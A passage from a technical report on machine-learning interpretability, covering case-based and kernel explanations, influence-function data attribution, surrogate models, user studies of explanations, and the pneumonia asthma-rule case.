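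Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on the task of naming the recipient. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in each family. But they used the circuits from those studies to decide which parts of the models they could safely alter. If each model has several working circuits, choosing a different one might have produced different variants and scores.

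## Explaining networks through similar cases, kernels and simpler models

When several circuits can account for the same behaviour, a bank might prefer an explanation in a familiar form. The bank could cite similar past cases, as a nearest-neighbour model does, or fit a decision tree to the network's outputs. Researchers have also rewritten networks as kernel machines. Putting a network into one of these forms is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that the result describes what the network did.

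### Similar cases

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, keep a trained network but replace its usual output with a vote among past cases. At each layer, their method finds the $k$ training cases whose internal values are most similar to those of the new case. If $\Omega_\lambda$ lists the labels of the neighbours at layer $\lambda$, the evidence against label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

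$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\big|.$$

The method then compares this count with the counts for labelled cases held out from training. A label's score is the share of those cases with at least as much evidence against their own correct label. The method predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has two layers and we use three neighbours at each. The neighbours of q are two refusals and one approval at the first layer, and three refusals at the second. One neighbour therefore counts against refusing q, and five count against approving it. If half of the separate cases had at least one neighbour against their correct label, and none had as many as five, the method predicts refusal for q with a credibility of 0.5.

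With 75 neighbours per layer, the vote's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on three image data sets. Credibility was also a better indicator of unfamiliar inputs than the original network's confidence. For distorted images and images of unknown classes, credibility was below 10%, while the network's confidence was 20% to 50%.

The neighbours' votes determine this method's output, but the original network's output depends only on its weights and the new input. The list of votes is also long. A four-layer network with 75 neighbours per layer would have 300, and the network would still determine which cases count as similar.

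A twin system explains a neural network's predictions without changing them. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) define it as a network and a nearest-neighbour program that run side by side on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the nearest-neighbour program explains them by retrieving similar cases, using feature weights extracted from the network. Their survey found 21 such systems, the earliest from 1999. One early method calculated a feature's weight by setting that feature to zero in every training case and averaging the change in the network's prediction.

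Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, describe a version for deep networks that compares feature contributions. If $h_j(x)$ is the value of neuron $j$ in the last hidden layer, and $w_{cj}$ is its weight towards the predicted class $c$, the contribution is

$$c_j(x) = w_{cj}\,h_j(x).$$

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors compares the values $h_j$ themselves, so a neuron with large values can dominate the search even if it hardly affects the prediction. In a network whose two neurons hold income and debt, with the weights 2/3 and −1/3 from the linear loan score, ranking by raw values puts q's neighbours in the order C, B, A, D. Ranking by contributions gives C, A, B, D, because a difference in income then counts twice as much as an equal difference in debt. The twin's scale comes from the model that made the decision, which is a justification that the plain nearest-neighbour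 model's scale lacked.

Twin systems can also retrieve or construct counterfactuals and semi-factuals. A semi-factual describes a change that would leave the output the same. In the linear loan model, q's debt must fall below 2 for the loan to be approved, so "Even if your debt fell to 2.1, we would still refuse you" is a semi-factual for q.

### When a similar case is not a cause

A retrieved case shows how the model treats similar inputs, but it may have had no effect on the model. Suppose a new applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 3, like B. A twin of the linear support vector machine would retrieve B to explain the approval. Yet retraining the machine without B gives the same boundary, so it would still approve the applicant. Retraining without C does move the boundary, even for applicants very different from C.

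Retraining a large network for every deleted case is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on case $z$, $\theta^*$ the fitted parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over $n$ training cases. Deleting $z$ removes its pull on the parameters, which shift by about $H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)/n$. The loss on a new case $z'$ then changes by about

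$$\Delta L(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z', \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

A positive value means that $z$ helped the model with $z'$.

We can check the first step on a model with one parameter, which predicts the same income for everybody and minimises the squared error. The best value for the four past cases is their average income, 3. For B, whose income is 5, the gradient is $2(3 - 5) = -4$, and the second derivative of the loss is 2. The estimated shift from deleting B is therefore $-4/(2 \times 4) = -0.5$. The true shift is −0.67, because the other three incomes average 2.33. The estimate is poor because B is a quarter of the data. With 1,000 cases, it would be within 0.1% of the true shift.

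Applying the formula to networks causes more serious problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard repairs make $H$ invertible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of deleting a case and retraining.

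### Tests against retraining

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies from 2020 to 2024 that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Newer methods approximate $H$ more carefully. Researchers now commonly test them by retraining a model on random subsets of its data and reporting the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

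Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran this test on GPT-2 small with 487 queries:

| Method | What it compares | Rank correlation | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | internal values | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |
| GradDot | gradients | 0.06 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF | compressed gradients, with an approximate $H$ | 0.34 | 4.8 minutes |
| EK-FAC | gradients, with a closer approximation of $H$ | 0.39 | 20 hours |

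RepSim retrieves cases much as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does, by the similarity of their internal values, but its scores barely predicted the effect of removing data. The result comes from one model and one collection of text, but it is strong evidence that cases can look similar to a trained network's internal values without having much causal effect on its output. The influence methods predicted the effect of removal much better, though a correlation of 0.39 still leaves many cases in the wrong order.

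Li and colleagues also applied their method to models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where repeated retraining was infeasible. They instead trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples and measured how much the probability of the output rose. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this increase was 0.99% for LoRIF and 0.14% for RepSim. This shows that training on the examples can make the output more likely, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

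*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating $H$. It fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, so that only a change in the data can change the model. It then calculates the exact derivative of the output with respect to each training case by working backwards through every training step. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of removing a random 1% of the instruction-tuning data, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

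*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that the exact derivative takes a lot of computation, because each prediction needs its own pass back through the whole training run. The method can also fail over long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivatives grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented the overflow, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2. On windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

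Even accurate scores may describe only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 with the old one. A block can therefore cause an answer in one model but not in another with the same recipe. Findings about kinds of data were more stable. After the researchers removed all the worked examples of arithmetic, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. The model may have needed the worked examples partly for their format, which matched the test's.

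Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the cases with high influence scores contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without sentences that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact. For outputs that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. The highest shares were 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts.

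These percentages probably understate how often the methods find real causes. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may still help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In one experiment on facts, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, for example Paris without France. Such sentences may have made "Paris" a more likely answer in general. A user who expects to see the source of the fact could mistake them for errors. The study did not check which of them were errors by retraining the model without individual sentences.

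### Writing a network as a kernel machine

A support vector machine's score is a sum of weighted similarities to past cases, and we can write a network's last layer in the same form. Suppose that the score is $f(x) = w \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ holds the values of the last hidden layer, and that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

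$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\, h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad a_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i)}.$$

Yeh and colleagues (2018) call the past cases in this sum "representer points". A case gets a large weight if changing its score would still lower the loss quickly.

The terms add up exactly, but a case's term is not the effect of deleting that case. The linear support vector machine, which has the same kind of sum, shows this. With the first set of case weights from earlier, A adds 4.17 to q's score, more than any other case. Yet if we delete A and retrain, q's score is still exactly −1/3, because the other weights and the offset change to compensate. In a network, the terms also leave out how the past cases shaped the hidden layers, because the formula treats $h$ as given.

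Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended this kind of sum to the whole network. Gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the gradients of the past cases. If the steps are very small, the chain rule gives the resulting change in the output for any input $x$:

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L_i'(t)\; \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \nabla f_t(x_i),$$

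where $L_i'(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on case $i$ with respect to its output at time $t$. Adding up these changes over training gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i(x)\,K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla f_t(x) \cdot \nabla f_t(x_i)\, dt.$$

Two inputs are similar under the path kernel $K$ if changing the parameters tended to move their outputs together during training. The weight $a_i(x)$ is the average of $-L_i'(t)$ over training, weighted by the similarity of $x$ and $x_i$ at each time $t$.

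That average makes the weight depend on the new input, unlike in a support vector machine. Suppose training has two equal stages, and $-L_A'$ is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Applicant q's similarity to A is 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second, while applicant r's is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both have the same total similarity to A, but A's weight is 1 for q and 0.2 for r.

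A bank using a support vector machine can publish one list of case weights that applies to every applicant. With the path kernel, it would need a new list for each applicant, calculated from the network's gradients throughout training. The formula also restricts the model much less than it seems to, because if the weights may depend on the input, we can write any function in this form with any positive kernel, for instance by setting $a_i(x) = f(x)/(n K(x, x_i))$. Domingos's result is informative because it shows how training produces the weights, and the resemblance to a support vector machine adds little.

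In some extremely wide networks, the gradients hardly change during training. The kernel is then nearly fixed and the weights on the training examples no longer depend on the input, so the network is much more like a support vector machine. But each similarity is still a sum over all the network's parameters, which is no easier to interpret than a Gaussian kernel.

### Simpler models fitted to the outputs

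Surrogate models do not use information about how the network was trained. As with support vector machines, the usual surrogate is a decision tree or a set of rules fitted to the model's outputs. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) also queries the network on artificial cases, so that it has enough data for branches that few real cases reach.

A surrogate can match every output of a network without showing how the network produces them. For example, the rule "flag the application if exactly one person has signed" gives the same outputs as both exclusive-or networks in the previous section, so the match is not evidence for either network's mechanism.

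High agreement can also hide the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a network refuses everybody from one district, where 1% of applicants live. A tree that ignores the district but otherwise matches the network would agree with it on at least 99% of applicants, and an auditor who read only the tree would miss the discrimination. Running the network again on the same applicants with a different district would reveal it.

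Other surrogates, such as LIME's linear model, approximate the network only around one case. In *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) fit a Bayesian network instead. By default, their method makes 300 copies of the case, changes each feature by a random amount within a set range, and runs the neural network on every copy. It then sorts the feature values into four bands and searches for a graph that fits the copies and their outputs. If the graph has more than ten variables, the user sees only those most directly connected to the outcome.

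The results depend heavily on the range. The linear loan model refuses every copy of q if we move income and debt by up to 0.1, but approves a quarter of the copies if we move both by up to 1. Moreira and colleagues found the same effect with a neural network that predicts diabetes. Their rules classed 92% of its predictions as high-confidence with a narrow range, but almost 80% as uncertain when the range reached half of each feature's scale.

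On the diabetes test data, the method also gave its high-confidence rating to most of the network's mistakes (57% of the false positives and 86% of the false negatives). The rating measures whether nearby inputs get the same output, so it can be high where the network is consistently wrong throughout a region.

Moreira and colleagues repeat the usual warning that a Bayesian network's arrows need not be causal. The sampling is another reason for caution, because it varies each feature separately, so the copies contain no information about how income and debt affect each other.

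### Networks built around prototypes

A designer can avoid the problem of imitation by building the comparison with past cases into the network. *This Looks Like That* (2019) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that learns a set of prototypes and ties each to a patch of a training image. For a new image, it finds the patch closest to each prototype, turns the distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. A user can see that a photograph got its label partly because one patch resembled, say, the wing of a bird in the training data.

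The similarity scores produce the output, so this explanation is more faithful than a twin system's. But the network compares its own internal values, and two patches can have similar values without looking alike. Suppose a loan network computes twice the income minus the debt and compares applicants only on the result. If the prototype D has a value of 1, an applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 19 matches it perfectly. The statement "this applicant resembles D" is true of the values the network compares, but it would mislead anyone who compared the two files.

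Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet for such mismatches in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* Changes to images that people would hardly notice, such as compression or carefully chosen noise, substantially changed the similarity scores. The noise could make a prototype of a bird's head match a different part of a bird's body. Because this noise was designed to fool the network, the result doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in ordinary photographs. The effect of compression is more worrying, because ordinary images often differ in how they are compressed. To find out what a prototype responds to, a designer can change the colour, texture and shape of a patch separately and measure how much each change lowers the score.

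## Experiments with people who use explanations

Suppose a loan officer can see that the linear support vector machine scored q by doubling the income, subtracting the debt and 4, and dividing the result by 3. This explanation is short and faithful, but it may not help the officer. Researchers have looked for four kinds of benefit: the officer might be able to predict what the model will do with the next applicant, notice when the model is wrong, make better lending decisions, or just feel that the model makes sense.

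An explanation can provide one of these benefits without the others. If a clerk typed q's debt as 3 instead of 1, the officer can use the formula to predict the refusal exactly. But the formula doesn't show that the 3 is a mistake, although the model would have approved q with the correct debt.

An explanation can improve decisions without helping people notice a model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and an officer accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 90% of its wrong ones. The officer makes 74 correct decisions by accepting 72 correct outputs and rejecting 2 wrong ones. If an explanation persuades the officer to accept every output, the total rises to 80, even though the officer no longer catches any errors. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. To outperform the model, the officer must reject more wrong outputs than correct ones.

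### Showing people the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the first three benefits in an early series of four large, preregistered experiments. In total, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, whose formula has the same form as a linear support vector machine's score. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions predicted the same rounded price for typical apartments, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to what participants were shown.

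The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output and reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

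To test whether people would notice the formula's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

One possible reason is that people who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. They guessed that it would predict a lower price, and this guess may have helped them because it was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

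The two later experiments suggest that the formula also distracted people. The third, in which participants estimated every price before learning about the model, found no difference in how well people corrected errors with or without the formula. The fourth didn't ask participants to guess the model's output, but those who saw the formula still corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual layout, people corrected the model more, and the effect of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A lender could use a similar warning for unusual applications. However, the participants were laypeople doing one kind of task, and a professional valuer might notice a third bathroom without a warning.

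### Similar cases and a network's mistakes

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, on a twin system, which explains a neural network's outputs by showing similar training cases. For example, if the network reads a handwritten 6 as a 1, the system might show a 1 from the training data that looks much like the 6. People who saw such cases judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. They also trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4%.

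In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. They found that showing people similar cases as explanations affected only how they perceived errors. According to Keane and colleagues, the similar cases did not offset people's negative view of a model that made errors.

A person who sees why a network's mistake was understandable may have learned something useful about the network. But they may also accept a mistake in a task where the right answer is less obvious than in reading digits. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading study in which, when the AI was confident but wrong, people overrelied on it more often if the explanation consisted of examples than if it consisted of features or rules.

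None of these studies tested a nearest-neighbour model that makes its own predictions. A bank using one would show applicants much the same kind of list, so the effect on errors may well be similar.

### What people make of Bayesian networks

Studies of Bayesian network explanations have mostly measured whether people feel that they understand. Sevilla and colleagues tested factor arguments, texts that follow the evidence through a network step by step. The example concerned lung disease, but the 25 participants worked in computing and engineering rather than medicine. The researchers excluded four who had rushed or misunderstood the task. The others rated the texts 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand how and why a probability had changed. An older method, which lists the evidence for and against a conclusion in stages, scored 3.15.

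A third text scored 3.24, slightly above the neutral midpoint, although it only stated how the probability had changed and gave no reasons. Such ratings are therefore weak evidence of understanding. A better test would be to ask participants what the network's output would be if the X-ray had been normal.

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people from various professions a network about a homicide case and four explanations of it: a tree of arguments, a set of scenarios, a table with several levels and a generated text. Thirteen people couldn't draw a conclusion from the table, which came from an earlier version of the method that scored 3.15 in the lung disease study. People had the fewest doubts about the conclusions they drew from the scenarios, but the case came from the paper that proposed the scenario method,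 which may have given the scenarios an advantage. Eleven people said the network itself gave the most insight. The researchers didn't check whether anybody's conclusions were right.

Another approach is to ask people what they consider a good explanation and see which formal method best matches their answers. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) did this with the kinds of examples that researchers had used to argue for their own methods. One was a disease network with the same structure as the earlier drug example, but with a genetic risk in place of the patient's sex, a vaccine in place of the drug, and disease in place of recovery. The other was the faulty circuit, retold as a story about alien diseases or lake ecology. In the first experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation for what had happened. The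 table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with how often people gave each explanation.

| Method | Disease network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation tree | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Most probable explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Earlier, non-causal tree | 0.17 | 0.08 |

On the disease network, 73% of people said that the patient had the genetic risk and had not been vaccinated. This corresponds to "a man who did not take the drug", the causal tree's top explanation in the drug example. On the circuit, 43% chose B and C together, and 40% chose A. People were as divided as the researchers had been, and a method that returns only one best explanation can't reproduce that division.

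A further 165 people rated ready-made explanations, and the researchers measured how much each method's ranking overlapped with each person's. The causal tree scored highest, with 3.00 out of a possible 3.5 on the disease network and 5.60 out of 7 on the circuit. Even unrelated rankings would average about 2.5 and 4.8. Both experiments suggest that people care more about causes and the strength of evidence than about which explanation is most probable. They don't show that people reason better when they receive the explanations they prefer.

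### Do explanations improve decisions?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions that researchers could mark as right or wrong. To put the studies on one scale, the meta-analysis uses the standardised mean difference, which is the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual accuracy:

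$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s}.$$

People who received AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no help ($d = 0.52$, 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone ($d = 0.09$, 7,706 participants). If accuracy is normally distributed, the smaller effect means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time (50% would mean no effect).

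Even this small effect may be an overestimate. The estimated effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Excluding the high-risk studies reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

| Type of explanation | Effect compared with AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
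|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between these types of explanation were not significant, but the intervals are wide enough that there could still be useful differences. The results also can't be used to rank the model families, because most of the studies used post hoc explanations. The "similar examples", for instance, were often cases that a separate method retrieved for a model other than nearest-neighbour.

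The evidence is similar for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's output. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review, found that people's performance depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations.

One likely reason for such small gains is that many explanations give people little new information about the right answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to test this. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations made little difference because they added almost no useful information to what people had already taken into account.

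Experts may gain little for the same reason. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who had received AI advice with one of 16 forms of explanation. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone. Combining their independent judgments with the AI's improved their accuracy by 3 percentage points. This method beat advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse in some tests on deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

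The success of independent judgments fits the apartment experiment in which people estimated prices before they saw the model. In both cases, people could form their own view before the model influenced them. A bank could try this by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the model's output.

### Explanations and overreliance

Explanations would be particularly valuable if they helped people reject wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this by recording people's answers after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study was small, and its results don't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

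Language models can also write explanations that are meant to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because people can outperform an AI only by disagreeing with it when it is wrong.

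*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge the AI's overall quality. The survey reports that explanations of individual predictions did not improve people's performance significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. A confidence score is much easier to produce than a causal account of a network, so it is a sensible control for future experiments.

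### Comparing all four families

None of these experiments gave the same people the same task with explanations from all four model families. None tested a display made for support vector machines, such as the nomogram, and the closest substitute is the apartment formula. We therefore can't combine the results into a ranking. The experiments also involved very different people and tasks, such as computer scientists rating texts about lung disease and laypeople pricing apartments.

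A fair comparison would need models that give the same outputs, as the apartment models mostly did. On the loan data, the one-neighbour model, the linear support vector machine, naive Bayes and the small network that computes the linear loan score all predict refusal for q. An officer could see, respectively, "C had a similar file and was refused", the linear formula, "a low income cuts the odds of approval to a third", or an attribution of the refusal to q's debt. But if q's debt were 1, naive Bayes would still predict refusal while the other three would predict approval. Researchers would have to choose applicants on whom all the models agree, including some on whom they are all wrong.

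The study would also need to measure all four outcomes. Participants could predict the models' outputs for new applicants, flag suspected errors, make lending decisions that researchers could compare with actual repayments, and rate their own understanding. At least some participants should be loan officers, since laypeople may have no relevant knowledge to add. A control group would see each prediction and its confidence without an explanation.

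The main practical obstacle is the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.09^2} \approx 1{,}900$$

people in each group. With four kinds of explanation and a control group, that comes to nearly 9,700 people, more than in all the studies that Haag combined for this comparison. Showing every participant all the explanations would require fewer people, but what they learned from one display could affect how they used the next. Haag excluded studies with such designs for this reason.

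## Case records and the accuracy cost of transparent models

In most of these experiments with people, the researchers already knew which of the model's outputs were wrong. When a hospital or bank applies a model to real data, someone has to find the errors. The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would survive, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home.

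In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. They trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The comparison included three of this report's four families, but not support vector machines, which were not yet in common use.

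| Model | Patient variables used | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 400) | 46 | 620,362 |
| Neural network | 46 | about 600 |
| Rules | 41 on average | 475 on average |
| Naive Bayes | 20 | 136 |
| Mixture of logistic regressions | 20 | 127 |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 111 |
| Logistic regression on variables from a Bayesian network search | 9 | 10 |

The eighth model was an ordinary logistic regression with 20 variables and nine interactions between them. For each model, the researchers took the patients it predicted would survive and counted how many had died. When the models picked out about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died, compared with 11% of the whole test set. The models differed greatly in size, and the smallest could almost fit on an index card, but their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other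 when they picked out anywhere from 10% to 60% of patients.

### The asthma rule

The 1997 paper lists asthma among its variables but reports no finding about it. The well-known finding comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. It reports that the rule-learning system, run on one of the pneumonia data sets, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, which is the pattern Lipton described. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

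The rule showed the pattern but not its cause. None of the 46 variables in the 1997 study records whether a patient went to intensive care, so someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply the cause.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that their data cover only hospital patients. Any model trained on these data therefore relies on the assumption that the kinds of patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues state a similar assumption. The assumption fails for asthma, although neither paper mentions this.

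Caruana and colleagues say that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the pattern too, but they report no test of this. Their inference is plausible, since the logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but people often retell the story as a discovery about a neural network. Caruana and colleagues also don't report how many patients had asthma or how many of those went to intensive care. No network sent asthmatic patients home, because the project rejected the networks before any clinical trial.

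According to the 2015 account, the team rejected the neural networks because they worried about patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive care, and a network might then class them as low-risk. The asthma pattern was not itself the reason, since the team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable.

The two papers also give different impressions of how much accuracy the project gave up. Caruana and colleagues describe the networks as the most accurate models, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one data set, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between their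 network and logistic regression on those patients, but they used a different measure.

### Reading and repairing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a model called a GA2M. It adds up a contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{P(\text{survival})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

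Each single-feature term is a curve, like those of a support vector machine with an additive kernel, and each pairwise term is a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed this. Researchers on the original project had not noticed the lung disease or chest pain patterns.

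The heart rate curve revealed a problem with the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient in the data had a recorded value in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. If a doctor had entered a healthy patient's actual heart rate, the model would have made a prediction for a range in which it had no training data.

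An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero stops asthma from wrongly lowering the prediction, but it also removes asthma from the model. To redraw the term, the expert has to choose how much asthma should raise the risk, and can't get that number from records of hospital patients.

### A network that recognised the hospital

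A misleading feature in an X-ray image may not have its own column or curve. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on images from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

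A network trained on images from two hospital systems scored 0.93 on new images from those systems but 0.82 on images from a third. The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images. Heat maps suggested that it relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

The outside test revealed the loss of accuracy, and the hospital-naming test showed that a shortcut was available. The heat maps helped to identify a clue once the researchers knew what to look for, but alone they would have been weak evidence because such maps have done poorly in controlled tests. The three results together don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from recognising the hospital, because the third system's patients and images may have differed in other ways.

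### Does transparency cost accuracy?

In many data sets, there may be no trade-off between accuracy and safety like the one the project appears to have made by choosing logistic regression. Marcinkevičs and Vogt attribute this view to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who designs readable models. Part of her argument is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If that set of models is large, it probably includes a simple one, which a designer can look for instead of explaining a complicated one.

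Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin's view for tables of medical records. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and training data on 195,901 patients.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
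| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M matched or beat the two less readable models, the random forest and the boosted trees, on both tasks. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but adding the reported gap of about 0.02 to logistic regression's score would put the old networks roughly level with the GA2M on pneumonia. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the largest contributions for one patient, as the researchers did for three, but nobody is likely to check every curve for another pattern like the asthma one.

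*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, did find that transparent models were less accurate. It compared small decision trees with more complex models while limiting how differently each could treat groups such as men and women. At the same limit, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate. That figure applies to single trees, which are more restricted than additive models, and to standard data sets from fairness research.

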